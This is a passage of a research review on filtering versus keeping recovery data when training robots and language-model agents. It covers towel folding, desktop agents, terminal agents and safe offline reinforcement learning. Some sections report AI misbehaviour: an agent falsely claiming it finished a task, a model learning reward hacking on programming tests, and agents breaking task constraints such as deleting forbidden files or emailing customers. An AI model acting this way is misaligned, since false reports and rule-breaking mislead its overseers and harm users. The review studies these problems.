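The formula in step 3 preserves the useful start of a failed attempt, such as a good approach to the cup. By halfway through the attempt, it has already reduced the label to an eighth of V.

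Liufu and colleagues compared several versions on a towel-folding task with a real two-armed robot. In half the tests, a person disturbed the robot once, for example by moving the towel. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| Training data | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 40% | 20% |
| With whole recovery recordings | 0% | not tested |
| With corrections only | 40% | 20% |
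| Full mixed data, no labels | 20% | 20% |
| Full mixed data, with a different progress estimator | 50% | 20% |
| Full mixed data, with RePO-VLA's labels | 70% | 70% |

Adding whole recovery recordings sharply lowered the success rate, and cutting out the errors restored it to its original level. Liufu and colleagues attribute the drop to causal confusion, in which the policy learns to treat an earlier mistake as the trigger for a correction. But their policy's input covers only the current moment, so it has no record of earlier mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the policy copied the errors or averaged them with the corrections. Instead of cutting out the errors, a developer whose policy has memory could keep them in its history without training it to produce them, as some developers do with language models.

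Across both conditions, the policy with labels succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the policy without labels in 4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The last three rows use four times the original 50 recovery recordings alongside 200 clean demonstrations, so about half the recordings contain a staged error. This could explain why the policy without labels did so badly.

The comparison with cutting alone is less clear. With the original 50 recovery recordings per task, cutting alone raised average success on four real tasks from 25 to 42.5 percent without disturbances and from 20 to 37.5 percent with them. The full method reached only 40 and 30 percent. Its headline result, a rise from 20 to 75 percent under disturbance, comes from two tasks with four times as much recovery data. Liufu and colleagues don't report results for cutting alone with the larger set, so some of the gain might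 have come from the extra recovery data rather than the labels.

The robot still folded towels successfully in 14 of 30 trials when the label input was set to 0, compared with 22 of 30 when it was set to 1. The label improved the robot's behavior but didn't cleanly separate competent folding from failure.

In simulation, Liufu and colleagues held the gripper open for about a second as it tried to grasp an object. Averaged over ten tasks, a policy trained only on successes completed about 15 percent of these trials, while the full RePO-VLA method completed 37 percent in standard scenes and 43 percent in randomized ones. The researchers also compared RePO-VLA with a reproduction of the offline part of RECAP, which labels each action by its estimated advantage. With twice the original recovery data, RECAP succeeded in 75 percent of trials without disturbances, against 70 percent for RePO-VLA,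 and in 60 percent with disturbances, against 65 percent. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so each difference is a single trial and means little.

### When the label is wrong

Separating the mistake from the correction is easier in RePO-VLA than in most methods because its recovery data has a known boundary between the two. In simulation, software injects the error and a planning program makes the correction. On the real robot, an operator deliberately creates a failure and then fixes it.

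Labels for the remaining failures depend on estimates and are sensitive to the exponent in the formula. An exponent of 1 leaves too much value on late actions near the failure, while an exponent of 10 removes nearly all the value of useful early actions. Success at towel folding was 70 percent with an exponent of 3 and 40 percent with 1 or 10.

The other progress estimator in the table can produce wrong labels during a recovery. After a failure, the scene may still look half finished, so the estimator can count progress the robot has lost. Its estimates also fluctuated when the robot backed up or tried to grasp again. Liufu and colleagues say these errors could keep harmful actions in the data and remove corrections. That would be consistent with the policy's 20 percent success rate after a disturbance, but they observed the errors in recordings and didn't directly test whether the errors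 caused that result.

### Finding errors in ordinary demonstrations

Most recordings have no marked boundary between error and repair. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, avoid looking for one. Their method, BED, discards any demonstration that doesn't fit with the others. It gives demonstration i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and trains a policy to minimize

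$$\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_t\big(\pi_\theta(s_{i,t})-a_{i,t}\big)^2\right)$$

where Hᵢ is the demonstration's length. The developer chooses what share of the demonstrations to keep, which fixes the sum of the weights. The cheapest way to reach that sum is to give high weights to demonstrations whose actions are easy to predict from the rest. BED can also penalize unusual paths and unusual endings.

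This works if correct demonstrations are more common and more alike than incorrect ones. However, many of the errors Sojib and Begum collected from robotics novices came from users who struggled with the controls but eventually finished the task. Their demonstrations may well contain recoveries, and BED aims to discard them. Sojib and Begum note that inefficient demonstrations in an earlier dataset helped make one policy more robust, mainly because they covered more states.

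In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) try to keep the good parts of bad demonstrations. GiB uses BED to pick out good demonstrations, then divides every demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and inserting it in the machine. For each subtask, it measures how far the recorded states lie from those in the good demonstrations, allowing for the normal variation among the good ones. It removes the subtasks with the highest average distance.

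In four simulated tasks, policies trained on GiB's data succeeded 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 71 percent for BED and 65 percent for all the data. The small advantage over BED could be due to chance. The difference was much larger when a real robot arm had to put a piece of broccoli in a drawer and close it, with success rates of 70 percent for GiB, 45 percent for BED and 15 percent for all the data.

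But a policy trained on only the 40 good demonstrations also succeeded just 15 percent of the time. If BED had classified every demonstration correctly, it would have kept exactly those 40, so its higher score must come from misclassified demonstrations or from variation between training runs and tests. This makes GiB's 70 percent harder to interpret. Two of the researchers also made the 20 bad demonstrations by imitating common user errors.

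The number of subtasks removed also matters. On the simulated square-nut task, removing 40 worked best. Removing fewer left bad examples in the data, and removing more left too little to learn from.

A more basic problem is that GiB scores each subtask by its average distance, so if a subtask contains both an error and its repair, GiB is likely to remove both. In one coffee demonstration, the robot nudged a pod upright. The distance rose sharply because this nudge was rare in the data, then fell as the robot returned to familiar states. Sojib and colleagues suggest using such declines to find recoveries, but GiB does not currently do this.

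Retries can also cause a demonstration to be divided into subtasks incorrectly, so GiB is least reliable on the demonstrations most likely to contain a recovery. On the real robot, a script sets the subtask boundaries using cues such as the gripper opening. If a person drops the broccoli and picks it up again, the extra cues can put the boundaries in the wrong places.

### Salvaging failed attempts

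*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a robotics project that kept only 12,000 of its 276,000 recorded episodes. The paper's method, SSDF, searches imperfect trajectories for short segments that resemble part of an expert demonstration. If a robot grasps a cabinet handle correctly but fails to open the door, SSDF can keep the grasping segment.

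The method first trains a network on all the data to represent states and actions. It then scores each segment by its similarity to the closest expert segment, keeps those above a threshold, and gives the better ones more weight in training. Wu and colleagues varied the threshold on a simulated task where a robot stacks one cube on another.

| Minimum score | Segments kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
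| 0 | 180,000 | 17.2% |
| 0.70 | 35,000 | 43.8% |
| 0.80 | 16,000 | 66.4% |
| 0.90 | 8,800 | 88.0% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 83.6% |

The best threshold kept about 5 percent of the imperfect data. A threshold that was too strict lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points, while one that was too lenient ruined the policy. A similar policy trained on expert data alone succeeded 81.6 percent of the time, so a developer who couldn't score the imperfect segments reliably would do better to discard them all.

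On five real-arm tasks, each with 30 successful and 70 failed recordings, SSDF raised average success from 39 to 45 percent. This suggests that failures can supplement a small set of successes, but they do so by adding more examples of what the expert already does. A segment that starts with a tilted cup would score poorly if no expert had tilted one, however well the operator recovered. Wu and colleagues' results therefore support keeping good early actions from failed recordings, but they aren't evidence for keeping recoveries.

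Which parts of a failed trajectory are worth keeping probably depends on what the successful recordings lack. If they contain too few good grasps, the start of a failed attempt may help. The developer needs the part after the error if the successful recordings contain no recoveries, and selecting segments by their similarity to expert data is a poor way to find it.

### Slips and deliberate danger

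Nearly all this evidence concerns people or robots trying to do the task properly. Sagheb and Losey (2025) make that assumption explicit in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*. Their method, Counter-BC, keeps erroneous actions but lets the policy replace each with a nearby action that fits a simpler overall pattern. If a person teaching a robot air hockey narrowly misses the puck, the policy can learn the hit she intended. Sagheb and Losey say the method suits teachers who share an intent.

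A driver who overtakes on a blind bend to save time does so intentionally. If most of the drivers in the data do the same, BED and GiB may treat a careful driver as the inconsistent one, and Counter-BC may move the careful driver's actions toward theirs. Progress labels don't solve this either. RePO-VLA gives every step of a successful trajectory the highest value, so overtaking on a blind bend would count as good driving if it ended safely.

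Sojib and Begum included intentional errors, such as picking up a spoon and throwing it on the table. But these errors ended in failure, so a check on the final state could catch them. They provide little evidence about dangerous behavior that completes the task.

A recovery can be useful even when the mistake before it was deliberate. Liufu and colleagues' operators deliberately put the robot in trouble, and the corrections were useful because the researchers knew where each one began. A reckless driver's escape from a skid could be just as useful, but a developer would need a separate measure of danger, such as speed on the approach to the bend, because the mistake may begin well before the car leaves its lane.

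## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent reads an instruction and a record of what has happened so far, writes a command or picks a place to click, sees the result, and repeats the process. Developers often train such agents by behavior cloning on recorded runs, usually keeping only those that passed a check at the end. Ding (2026) estimates in *AgentHER* that standard methods discard 60 to 75 percent of the runs they collect.

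This is an outcome filter, like the one that dropped the crashes on the windy road. A language-model agent can copy a typed command exactly, which a robot can't do with a steering angle, but the agent's mistakes last longer. Once a drifting car returns to its lane, the error is gone, but a wrong number in a spreadsheet stays until someone corrects it, and later steps may build on it.

Most research on recovery in agents measures whether they complete their tasks and provides little evidence about whether they cause harm while working on them.

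### How many recoveries a success filter keeps

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites or edited documents. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents made 1,403 errors and fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. In one run, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem on the next step, and reopened the airline's site.

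A success filter would keep many of these quick repairs. In successful runs that contained errors, agents fixed an average of 71.9 percent of the errors, compared with 37.8 percent in failed runs. The filter would also keep the unfixed errors in successful runs and delete the repairs in failed ones.

Of the 727 runs that contained an error, the agents completed 60.0 percent of those in which they fixed every error and 20.6 percent of those in which they fixed none. This is only a correlation. Easy tasks may be easier to finish and may also lead to errors that are easier to fix, so teaching an agent to fix its errors might raise success by much less than 39 points.

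The agents completed only 18.0 percent of the runs in which they fixed some errors but not others. These runs must contain at least two errors, so they may come from harder tasks. A single unfixed error may also often have been enough to ruin the task.

A weaker model's runs may contain far fewer recoveries. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on tasks that require several rounds of tool use. About 84 percent of its runs contained an error, and it later fixed only 18.7 percent of the faulty steps. Duan and colleagues used different tasks and judged errors differently, so the model's size may not explain the whole gap.

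### Training an agent on its own failures

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind RaC) studied errors that agents failed to fix. The agents operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and most could also type commands. In one run, a user asked for his usual restaurant order. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished.

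Delays like this were common. The median gap between the mistake and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps among the failures in the test set. Only 19.1 percent of the original mistakes were faulty actions, such as a wrong click. Most were planning or perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year.

The researchers turned failures into recovery demonstrations as follows:

1. Join several computer tasks so that later ones depend on the results of earlier ones, and work out the correct value at every step.
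2. Let several agents attempt the combined tasks, and keep the failures that an automatic check confirms.
3. Compare each failure with the correct values to find its root cause, the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and that made the task impossible to complete as things stood.
4. Cut the run at several depths, from 0 to 25 steps after the root cause, and recreate the state of the computer at each cut.
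5. Let the model being trained continue from there with a hint that identifies the wrong step. If it keeps failing, give it more detailed hints, and finally let a teacher model try once.
6. Keep the first continuation that completes the task, and remove the hint.

This produced 8,577 recovery demonstrations. Training then minimized

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r^{*}\mid l,\,H_c)\big]$$

where l is the instruction, H_c is everything that happened before the cut, including the mistake, and r* is the successful continuation. The model reads the mistake as part of its input, but the formula gives it no credit for predicting the mistake. Some robot researchers get a similar result by cutting their recordings where the correction begins, but then the policy can't see what went wrong.

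Leaving the mistake out of the objective may not always be necessary. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues trained language models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. Some solutions contained wrong steps, each immediately corrected. Models trained on these solutions were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free data, even when the objective included the wrong steps. However, an immediate correction is probably much easier to learn from than one that comes 17 steps later.

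### Recoveries against an equal amount of success

To test whether recovery data helps only because it is more data, Hu, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the recoveries and another on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. In the table, "completed" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The results for inherited failures are averages over all six depths.

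| Training data | Noticed an inherited error | Completed the task after inheriting an error | Completed from a clean start, familiar applications | Completed from a clean start, live websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recoveries improved error detection about four times as much as training on successful runs, and improved completion of familiar tasks from a clean start about three times as much. It also helped on live websites outside the training environment. This is stronger evidence for recovery data than Ge and colleagues' robot experiment, which didn't compare equal amounts of data.

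The two training sets may still differ in quality. Hints, and sometimes a teacher model, guided the recoveries, so some of the gain could come from imitating more careful work.

The awareness scores also need caution, because every test began after a real error and a language model judged only whether the agent's reasoning mentioned a problem with the earlier work. An agent that habitually reported problems could therefore score well. But the trained model's success from a clean start rose, and it would probably have fallen if the model had begun to report problems too readily.

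### Noticing an error without fixing it

Even after recovery training, the model rarely completed a task that had already gone wrong. Training raised its success rate from 1.2 to 4.7 percent when it took over immediately after the mistake, but it still completed no tasks when it took over 20 or 25 steps later. It did make more partial progress after training. Its average score for meeting a task's requirements rose from 5.0 to 16.1 percent across all takeover points.

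More capable agents also struggled to recover from errors. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0 percent of the familiar tasks from a clean start, but at most 25.5 percent when it took over from one of its own failed attempts. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the errors, because the takeover tasks were longer and included only ones the agent had already failed.

Noticing the error made little difference. Averaged over six agents, runs in which the agent noticed a problem passed the final check 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for the others. Both figures are higher than the agents' average rate of completing a task in at least one of three attempts, which is about 7 percent. The two measures must therefore use different tests of success, so only the small difference between the two groups is informative. Hu, Li and colleagues found that agents often identified a problem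 but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

Late repairs may be harder partly because the agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so 25 steps after a mistake they could no longer see the screen where it happened. GPT 5.5 noticed errors more often at 25 steps than at 20 (21.0 percent, up from 16.2) but completed fewer tasks (18.9 percent, down from 25.5). It may have noticed more errors because the consequences were easier to see by then, and completed fewer tasks because the cause was harder to find. The failures tested at the two depths also differed somewhat, which could explain part of the change.

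These results fit Duan and colleagues' finding that agents fix about half their errors. CUA-Recovery includes only failed runs and mistakes that the agent never undid, so it leaves out quick repairs. A success filter probably does the opposite, keeping quick repairs and deleting most of the cases in which a mistake stayed hidden for a long time, which are the cases an agent most needs to learn from.

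### Filtering the repair and keeping the mistake

A developer can also filter recoveries strictly. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. They saved the computer's state at the end of each failed run and had a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. They told the model that the attempt had failed but not which tests had failed, so it had to find the problem itself.

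They kept a repair only if it met four conditions:

1. It passed the task's final test.
2. Its messages and commands had the right format.
3. It didn't break any of the task's explicit rules.
4. It didn't keep repeating a failed command without a useful change.

For the last two conditions, simple rules flagged suspicious repairs, and a language model reviewed each one in context. The context matters because a legitimate repair can also take several tries.

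The third condition is the closest thing in this research to a safety filter. Suppose a task forbids deleting files, and the agent fixes a full disk by deleting old backups. The repair might pass the final test, but the filter would remove the trajectory.

The filter applies only to the repair. The failed run stays in the model's input, however badly it went, and the training objective again covers only the repair. This partly resolves the dilemma of unsafe trajectories, because a developer can hold the recovery to a high standard without deleting the dangerous situation it starts from. It works when the developer can restore that situation and have someone competent continue from it, which is much easier on a computer than in a skidding car.

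Xie and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. A fifth of this practice started from the model's own failures, most recent first. As with DAgger, this kept the recovery practice close to the current model's mistakes.

The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 20.2 to 34.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, and from 45.2 to 58.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The training combined imitation of a stronger model, ordinary reinforcement learning and recovery practice, so these gains don't show how much recovery practice contributed. As more direct evidence, Xie and colleagues report that the trained model recovered from errors more often than one trained with standard reinforcement learning in all five categories of error they examined.

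### Better recovery without fewer mistakes

Reinforcement learning can teach recovery without demonstrations of it, because an agent that fixes its errors succeeds more often. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's actions before and after such training, starting both versions from the same situations in a grid game called FrozenLake and a programming task called DeepCoder-MT. To create error states, the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn.

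| Result | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model acted better, ordinary states | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model acted better, error states | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from error states before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from error states after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes but no better at choosing its next action in general. One likely reason is that the reward depends only on the final result, so a wrong first attempt carries no penalty if the agent has time to try again.

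The benefit of training depended on having enough steps. With the full number of steps, the trained model solved 72.4 percent of FrozenLake games in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 61.6 percent for the untrained model. With a quarter of the steps, it solved 28.7 percent, slightly less than the untrained model's 30.3 percent.

The experiments measured only task performance, but this has a clear implication for safety. On the windy road, a better escape rate could outweigh more frequent excursions. But if an action can't be undone, being good at recovery doesn't help, and the agent that makes fewer errors is safer. Zhu and colleagues warn that their findings are especially concerning for irreversible actions, such as some financial or database operations.

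Changing the step limit at random during training partly solved the problem. Under a tight limit, the agent has little time to repair mistakes, so it has to act well from the start. On FrozenLake, success with a quarter of the steps rose from 28.7 to 37.6 percent, and success with the full number of steps rose slightly to 73.5 percent.

Li and Cai reached a different conclusion about ordinary reinforcement learning. In their tests, it reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the share that the agent later fixed. The studies may disagree because Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the model in the same error states, while Li and Cai counted repairs in each model's own runs. If training had eliminated the easy errors, the remaining ones would be harder to fix, and the repair rate could stay flat even if the agent had become better at repairs.

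Li and Cai then added practice at recovery. They looked for points where two attempts at the same task diverged and led to different results, and for points where the agent was stuck in a loop. They restored the situation, gave the agent a hint from a stronger model, and let it continue. They removed the hint during training, as Hu, Li and colleagues did. The gains were modest. The share of faulty steps that the agent fixed was 2.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its overall task score was 45.4, compared with 43.2 for a version with the same method of assigning credit but no recovery practice.

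### Giving a failed run a different goal

A failed run may be a good demonstration of some other task. Ding gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit. The run failed, but it would have succeeded with a slightly higher limit. Ding's method, AgentHER, discards runs with serious reasoning errors. It has a language model write a new request that the run does satisfy, and a different model has to agree that the two match. Human reviewers judged 97.1 percent of the accepted matches on a set of website tasks to be valid.

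The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates on 200 new website tasks. Ding had 500 successful runs and 3,000 failed runs available.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Failures, each marked as a failure | 14.5% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Even training on unaltered failures improved the model, perhaps because it learned from them how to operate websites. Marking them as failures added almost nothing. Giving the runs new goals helped much more, and extra data alone doesn't explain that gain, since random goals produced a success rate of only 20.4 percent. Some of AgentHER's gain came from additional training that taught the model to prefer the new goal to the old one. Without that training, the success rate was 24.0 percent.

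AgentHER salvages useful data that a success filter would delete, but it isn't designed to teach recovery. Once a run is assigned a goal that it meets, it counts as a correct performance, and nothing in it indicates that there was an error to notice or undo.

Changing the goal of a failed run could also hide a safety violation. Nearly a third of the failures on the website tasks broke a constraint in the request, and those runs were among the most useful after relabeling. Dropping a price limit from the request is harmless. But if the original request told an agent not to email customers and it emailed them anyway, the new request might ask it to email customers, and the model would learn the action without the rule against it. A developer could prevent this by excluding runs that broke a safety rule, but that would again delete any recoveries they contained.

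### Recovering from harmful behavior

None of the agent experiments above measures harm directly. The closest parallel in safety research concerns chatbots that begin to give a harmful answer. Ordinary safety training mostly shows a model refusing from the first word, so the model has few examples of stopping partway through an unsafe answer. Similarly, an imitator that has only seen cars in the middle of the lane has no examples of steering back to it.

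In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts unsafely and then turns into a refusal. Models trained this way were more likely to return to safe behavior after an unsafe start. This is direct evidence that recovery examples can reduce harm, but recovery is simple in this setting because the model only has to stop and refuse. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file also has to deal with the consequences.

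Other safety research shows that deleting bad outcomes can leave their causes in the data. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. They prompted a model to cheat on programming problems, deleted every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the honest solutions without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. The model cheated more often after this training.

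The researchers' explanation is that the reasoning in the honest solutions still dwelt on the test and how to exploit it, and that the model learned to think this way. A driver's risky habits can likewise remain in the data after unsafe trajectories are removed. If an agent writes out its reasoning, a developer can at least check it for signs of this thinking before using the run as training data.

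## Whether better recovery means greater safety

Researchers who favor filtering mostly count safety violations, while those who favor recovery data mostly count completed tasks, such as hanging shirts, inserting disks or doing computer work. A policy can improve on one measure and get worse on the other, so the two groups' results don't necessarily conflict.

### More successes and more collisions

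Suppose a robot arm puts a cup on a shelf in 60 percent of its attempts, and each attempt has a 2 percent chance of knocking another cup to the floor and breaking it. If the robot stops after one attempt, 100 runs produce about 60 successes and 2 broken cups. If it can recover from 90 percent of its failed attempts and try again, it averages about 1.56 attempts per run, so 100 runs produce about 94 successes and 3.1 broken cups. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss the extra breakages.

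However, the two robots are equally dangerous per completed task. Both break about 3.3 cups for every 100 they put on the shelf, because both need the same number of attempts per success. Retrying adds harm only if the other robot's failed tasks would have been left undone. This comparison assumes that the recovery movements never break anything, which is optimistic in a crowded cupboard.

Counting violations can mislead a developer too. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) trained policies to steer a ship through the Singapore Strait, using about two years of recorded ship movements. The ship received a penalty point for a close encounter, defined as coming within 555 meters of another vessel. They compared their own method, BCRL, with three earlier methods in the most crowded fifth of the recorded scenarios.

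| Who steered | Close-encounter rate | Reached the destination | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% | 4.4 m/s |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 3.7 m/s |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 5.7 m/s |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 8.5 m/s |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 21.4 m/s |

The policy with the fewest close encounters never reached its destination. It traveled at about 42 knots, nearly five times the captains' average speed, which is unsafe in a crowded strait. The penalty depended only on distance, so it didn't account for speed. The other ships replayed their recorded routes and couldn't react to the policy's ship.

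### When a violation is still avoidable

Neither measure separates mistakes that can be undone from those that can't. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stopped truck, on a road too narrow to swerve. If it can slow by 8 meters per second every second, it needs 25 meters to stop. The driver can still avoid a collision with 30 meters left, but by 20 meters it is unavoidable, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

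Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, built a method called FISOR around this difference. They use a function h(s) that is above zero when state s breaks a safety rule, and define

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t)$$

where the episode starts in s. This is the worst violation that the best possible policy would still commit. The feasible region contains every state where V_h* is zero or less, which means that at least one policy can avoid all violations from there. The car is in the feasible region at 30 meters and outside it at 20.

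Outside the region, a policy can no longer avoid a violation, so it needs a different objective. With 20 meters left, braking hard reduces the collision speed from 20 meters a second to about 9. Training a policy only to avoid collisions gives it no basis for choosing the slower one.

By this definition, every trajectory that enters an infeasible state eventually contains a violation, if the recording runs long enough. A strict filter that deletes all trajectories with violations therefore deletes every example of what to do outside the feasible region, including hard braking at 20 meters. It keeps some recoveries, such as drives in which someone braked in time from 30 meters.

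As with any cost filter, the number of recoveries kept depends on what counts as a violation. If touching the road edge counts, a car at the edge is infeasible even if it can return a moment later, because the maximum in the formula includes the present moment.

### Filtering inside the region and recovering outside it

FISOR estimates V_h* from recordings of safe and unsafe behavior. It also estimates Q_h*(s, a), the worst violation if the policy takes action a first and then acts as safely as possible. Zheng and colleagues' version for imitation then clones each recorded action with the weight

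$$w(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{inside the region, if } Q_h^*(s,a)\le 0\\ 0 & \text{inside the region, if } Q_h^*(s,a)>0\\ e^{-\alpha\,(Q_h^*(s,a)-V_h^*(s))} & \text{outside the region}\end{cases}$$

where α is a positive constant. Inside the region, this works as a filter on single actions and drops any that would make a violation unavoidable. Outside, it keeps all the recorded actions but favors those that lead to smaller violations. If a driver follows a truck too closely and then brakes hard, the policy can learn the braking without learning to follow too closely. FISOR's main version also favors actions with high rewards inside the region.

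In a small test world, FISOR started in both feasible and infeasible states. From the infeasible ones, it first left the dangerous area and then took a safe path to the goal.

One experiment also removed the infeasible states from the policy's training by setting their weight to zero. It used six DSRL tasks in which a simulated car pushes objects, presses buttons or drives to a goal. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

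| Task | Full FISOR | Without training in infeasible states |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 |

The average cost rose almost eightfold, from 0.53 to 4.09. This is strong evidence that training a policy on what to do in trouble can reduce safety violations as well as improve task success. It also shows that even when a policy's ordinary actions are carefully filtered, it can still get into trouble often enough for recovery to matter.

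The test differs somewhat from ordinary filtering. DSRL's safe-only clones are still trained on some recoveries, because the cost limit allows some violations, while the ablated version of FISOR had no training at all in the states it classified as infeasible. The costs also add up over an episode, so the test rewards leaving a hazard quickly but provides little evidence about harm that happens once and can't be undone.

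Much of FISOR's recovery on these tasks may come from copying the recordings. DSRL doesn't supply h, so Zheng and colleagues set it to −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones. With only two values, a long violation counts as no worse than a short one, and the weights do little to favor ending a violation quickly. If the policy does leave hazards quickly, it probably learned this from demonstrators who did.

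Across 26 DSRL tasks, the full FISOR method stayed within limits of 5 or 10 penalty points per episode, which are stricter than the benchmark's own. A policy cloned from all the data exceeded the limit every time. Zheng and colleagues didn't include a policy cloned from only the safe data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement filtering alone would have achieved. On two tasks, FISOR's reward was slightly below the lowest in the data, so it may have stayed safe there by doing very little.

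### A budget for bad luck

A strict feasible region is hard to use when outcomes are partly random. On the windy road, a gust can push the car to the edge from anywhere, so if touching the edge counts as a violation, no state is certain to be safe.

Brahmanage and Kumar replace the yes-or-no test with a budget. Let V_C*(s) be the lowest average cost that any policy could achieve from state s onward, and let Q_C*(s, a) be the same after taking action a first. A state is safe for a budget δ if V_C*(s) ≤ δ, and an action is safe if Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. Leaving out the discount on later costs, the budget after each step becomes

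$$\delta_{\text{next}}=V_C^*(s_{\text{next}})+\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)$$

Suppose the budget is 3 and the most careful driving from the car's current position has an average cost of 2, which leaves 1 to spare. The policy drives carefully, but a gust pushes the car to the edge, where the average cost is 5 even with careful driving. The new budget is 5 + (3 − 2) = 6, so the policy still has 1 to spare. A policy with a fixed cost target, such as the Constrained Decision Transformer, could have a target that no recorded driver met from the edge.

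Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the policy's average cost stays within the original budget if the cost estimates are exact and the policy takes only safe actions. But a single drive can have a much higher cost than the average. If a crash counts as 100 points, a budget of 1 point allows a crash in one drive out of a hundred. Where a crash would cause irreversible harm, a developer would need to give it a very large cost or limit crashes separately.

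BCRL keeps every recording. For each recorded step, training picks a random budget that is at least the step's estimated future cost. Steps that lead toward a crash appear only with large budgets, so training does little to make a policy copy them when it runs on a small budget. A recovery from the edge can appear with any budget that covers its estimated future cost, even if the driver was reckless beforehand.

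BCRL's average cost was within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, though only just on two of them (0.98 and 0.99). The safe-only clone stayed within the limit on 31. BCRL also earned more reward on average in all three simulators, and its average cost was lower than the safe-only clone's in two of them. In the driving tasks, its cost was higher (0.81 against 0.58), but its reward was almost four times as high. On "hardsparse", where filtering had made driving more dangerous, BCRL's cost was 0.76 and the safe-only clone's was 3.25.

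A better filter can come close to this. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) deletes every trajectory over the cost limit and then changes the cost labels on the rest. If the limit is 10 and a trajectory cost 3, the method adds 7 to its label at every step, so that the label starts at 10 like all the others. When the developer requests a cost of 10, the policy can then use what it learned from every safe trajectory, including those that stayed well below the limit. This method met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks, so deleting unsafe trajectories is not a serious handicap on most of DSRL.

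### Where the tests start

A policy tested on DSRL may have little need to recover from serious trouble. The benchmark's example code starts each episode with the simulator's ordinary reset, and Liu and colleagues don't mention unsafe starts when they describe their tests.

None of these DSRL results shows how a policy cloned only from safe trajectories behaves when it starts in an unsafe state. Zheng and colleagues' small test world included infeasible starting states, but FISOR had trained on both safe and unsafe behavior. Ge and colleagues trained a robot only on successes and then started it in failed states, where it never completed a task. However, they measured task completion, not damage.

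### Smaller datasets and different drivers

Filtering shrinks the dataset, which tends to make the trained policy worse. DSRL's safe-only clones had lower costs despite training on less data, so the comparison may understate the benefit of filtering.

Studies of recovery often have the opposite bias, because the policy trained on recoveries is also trained on more recordings, as in Ge and colleagues' first comparison. Developers therefore need to match the size of the training sets, preferably by counting steps rather than drives, because drives that end in a crash are shorter.

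Filtering can also change whose behavior the policy copies. Suppose a careful driver and a nervous driver each record 500 drives, and the filter keeps 400 of the careful driver's and 100 of the nervous driver's. The careful driver's share of the data rises from 50 to 80 percent. The filtered clone may be safer because it copies the careful driver more in every situation, rather than because the unsafe drives are gone.

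To separate these effects, a developer could train another clone on 500 unfiltered drives, 400 from the careful driver and 100 from the nervous one. If this clone is as safe as the filtered one, the benefit came from choosing the better driver, and the developer could have gotten it without deleting her recoveries. This problem is especially likely with DSRL because it mixes recordings from more and less careful programs.

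The way Liu and colleagues recorded the data may also favor filtering. They kept the programs' actions fairly random to vary the recordings, so even the safe trajectories probably include many small errors and corrections that a steady human driver would rarely make.

### An experiment that would separate the views

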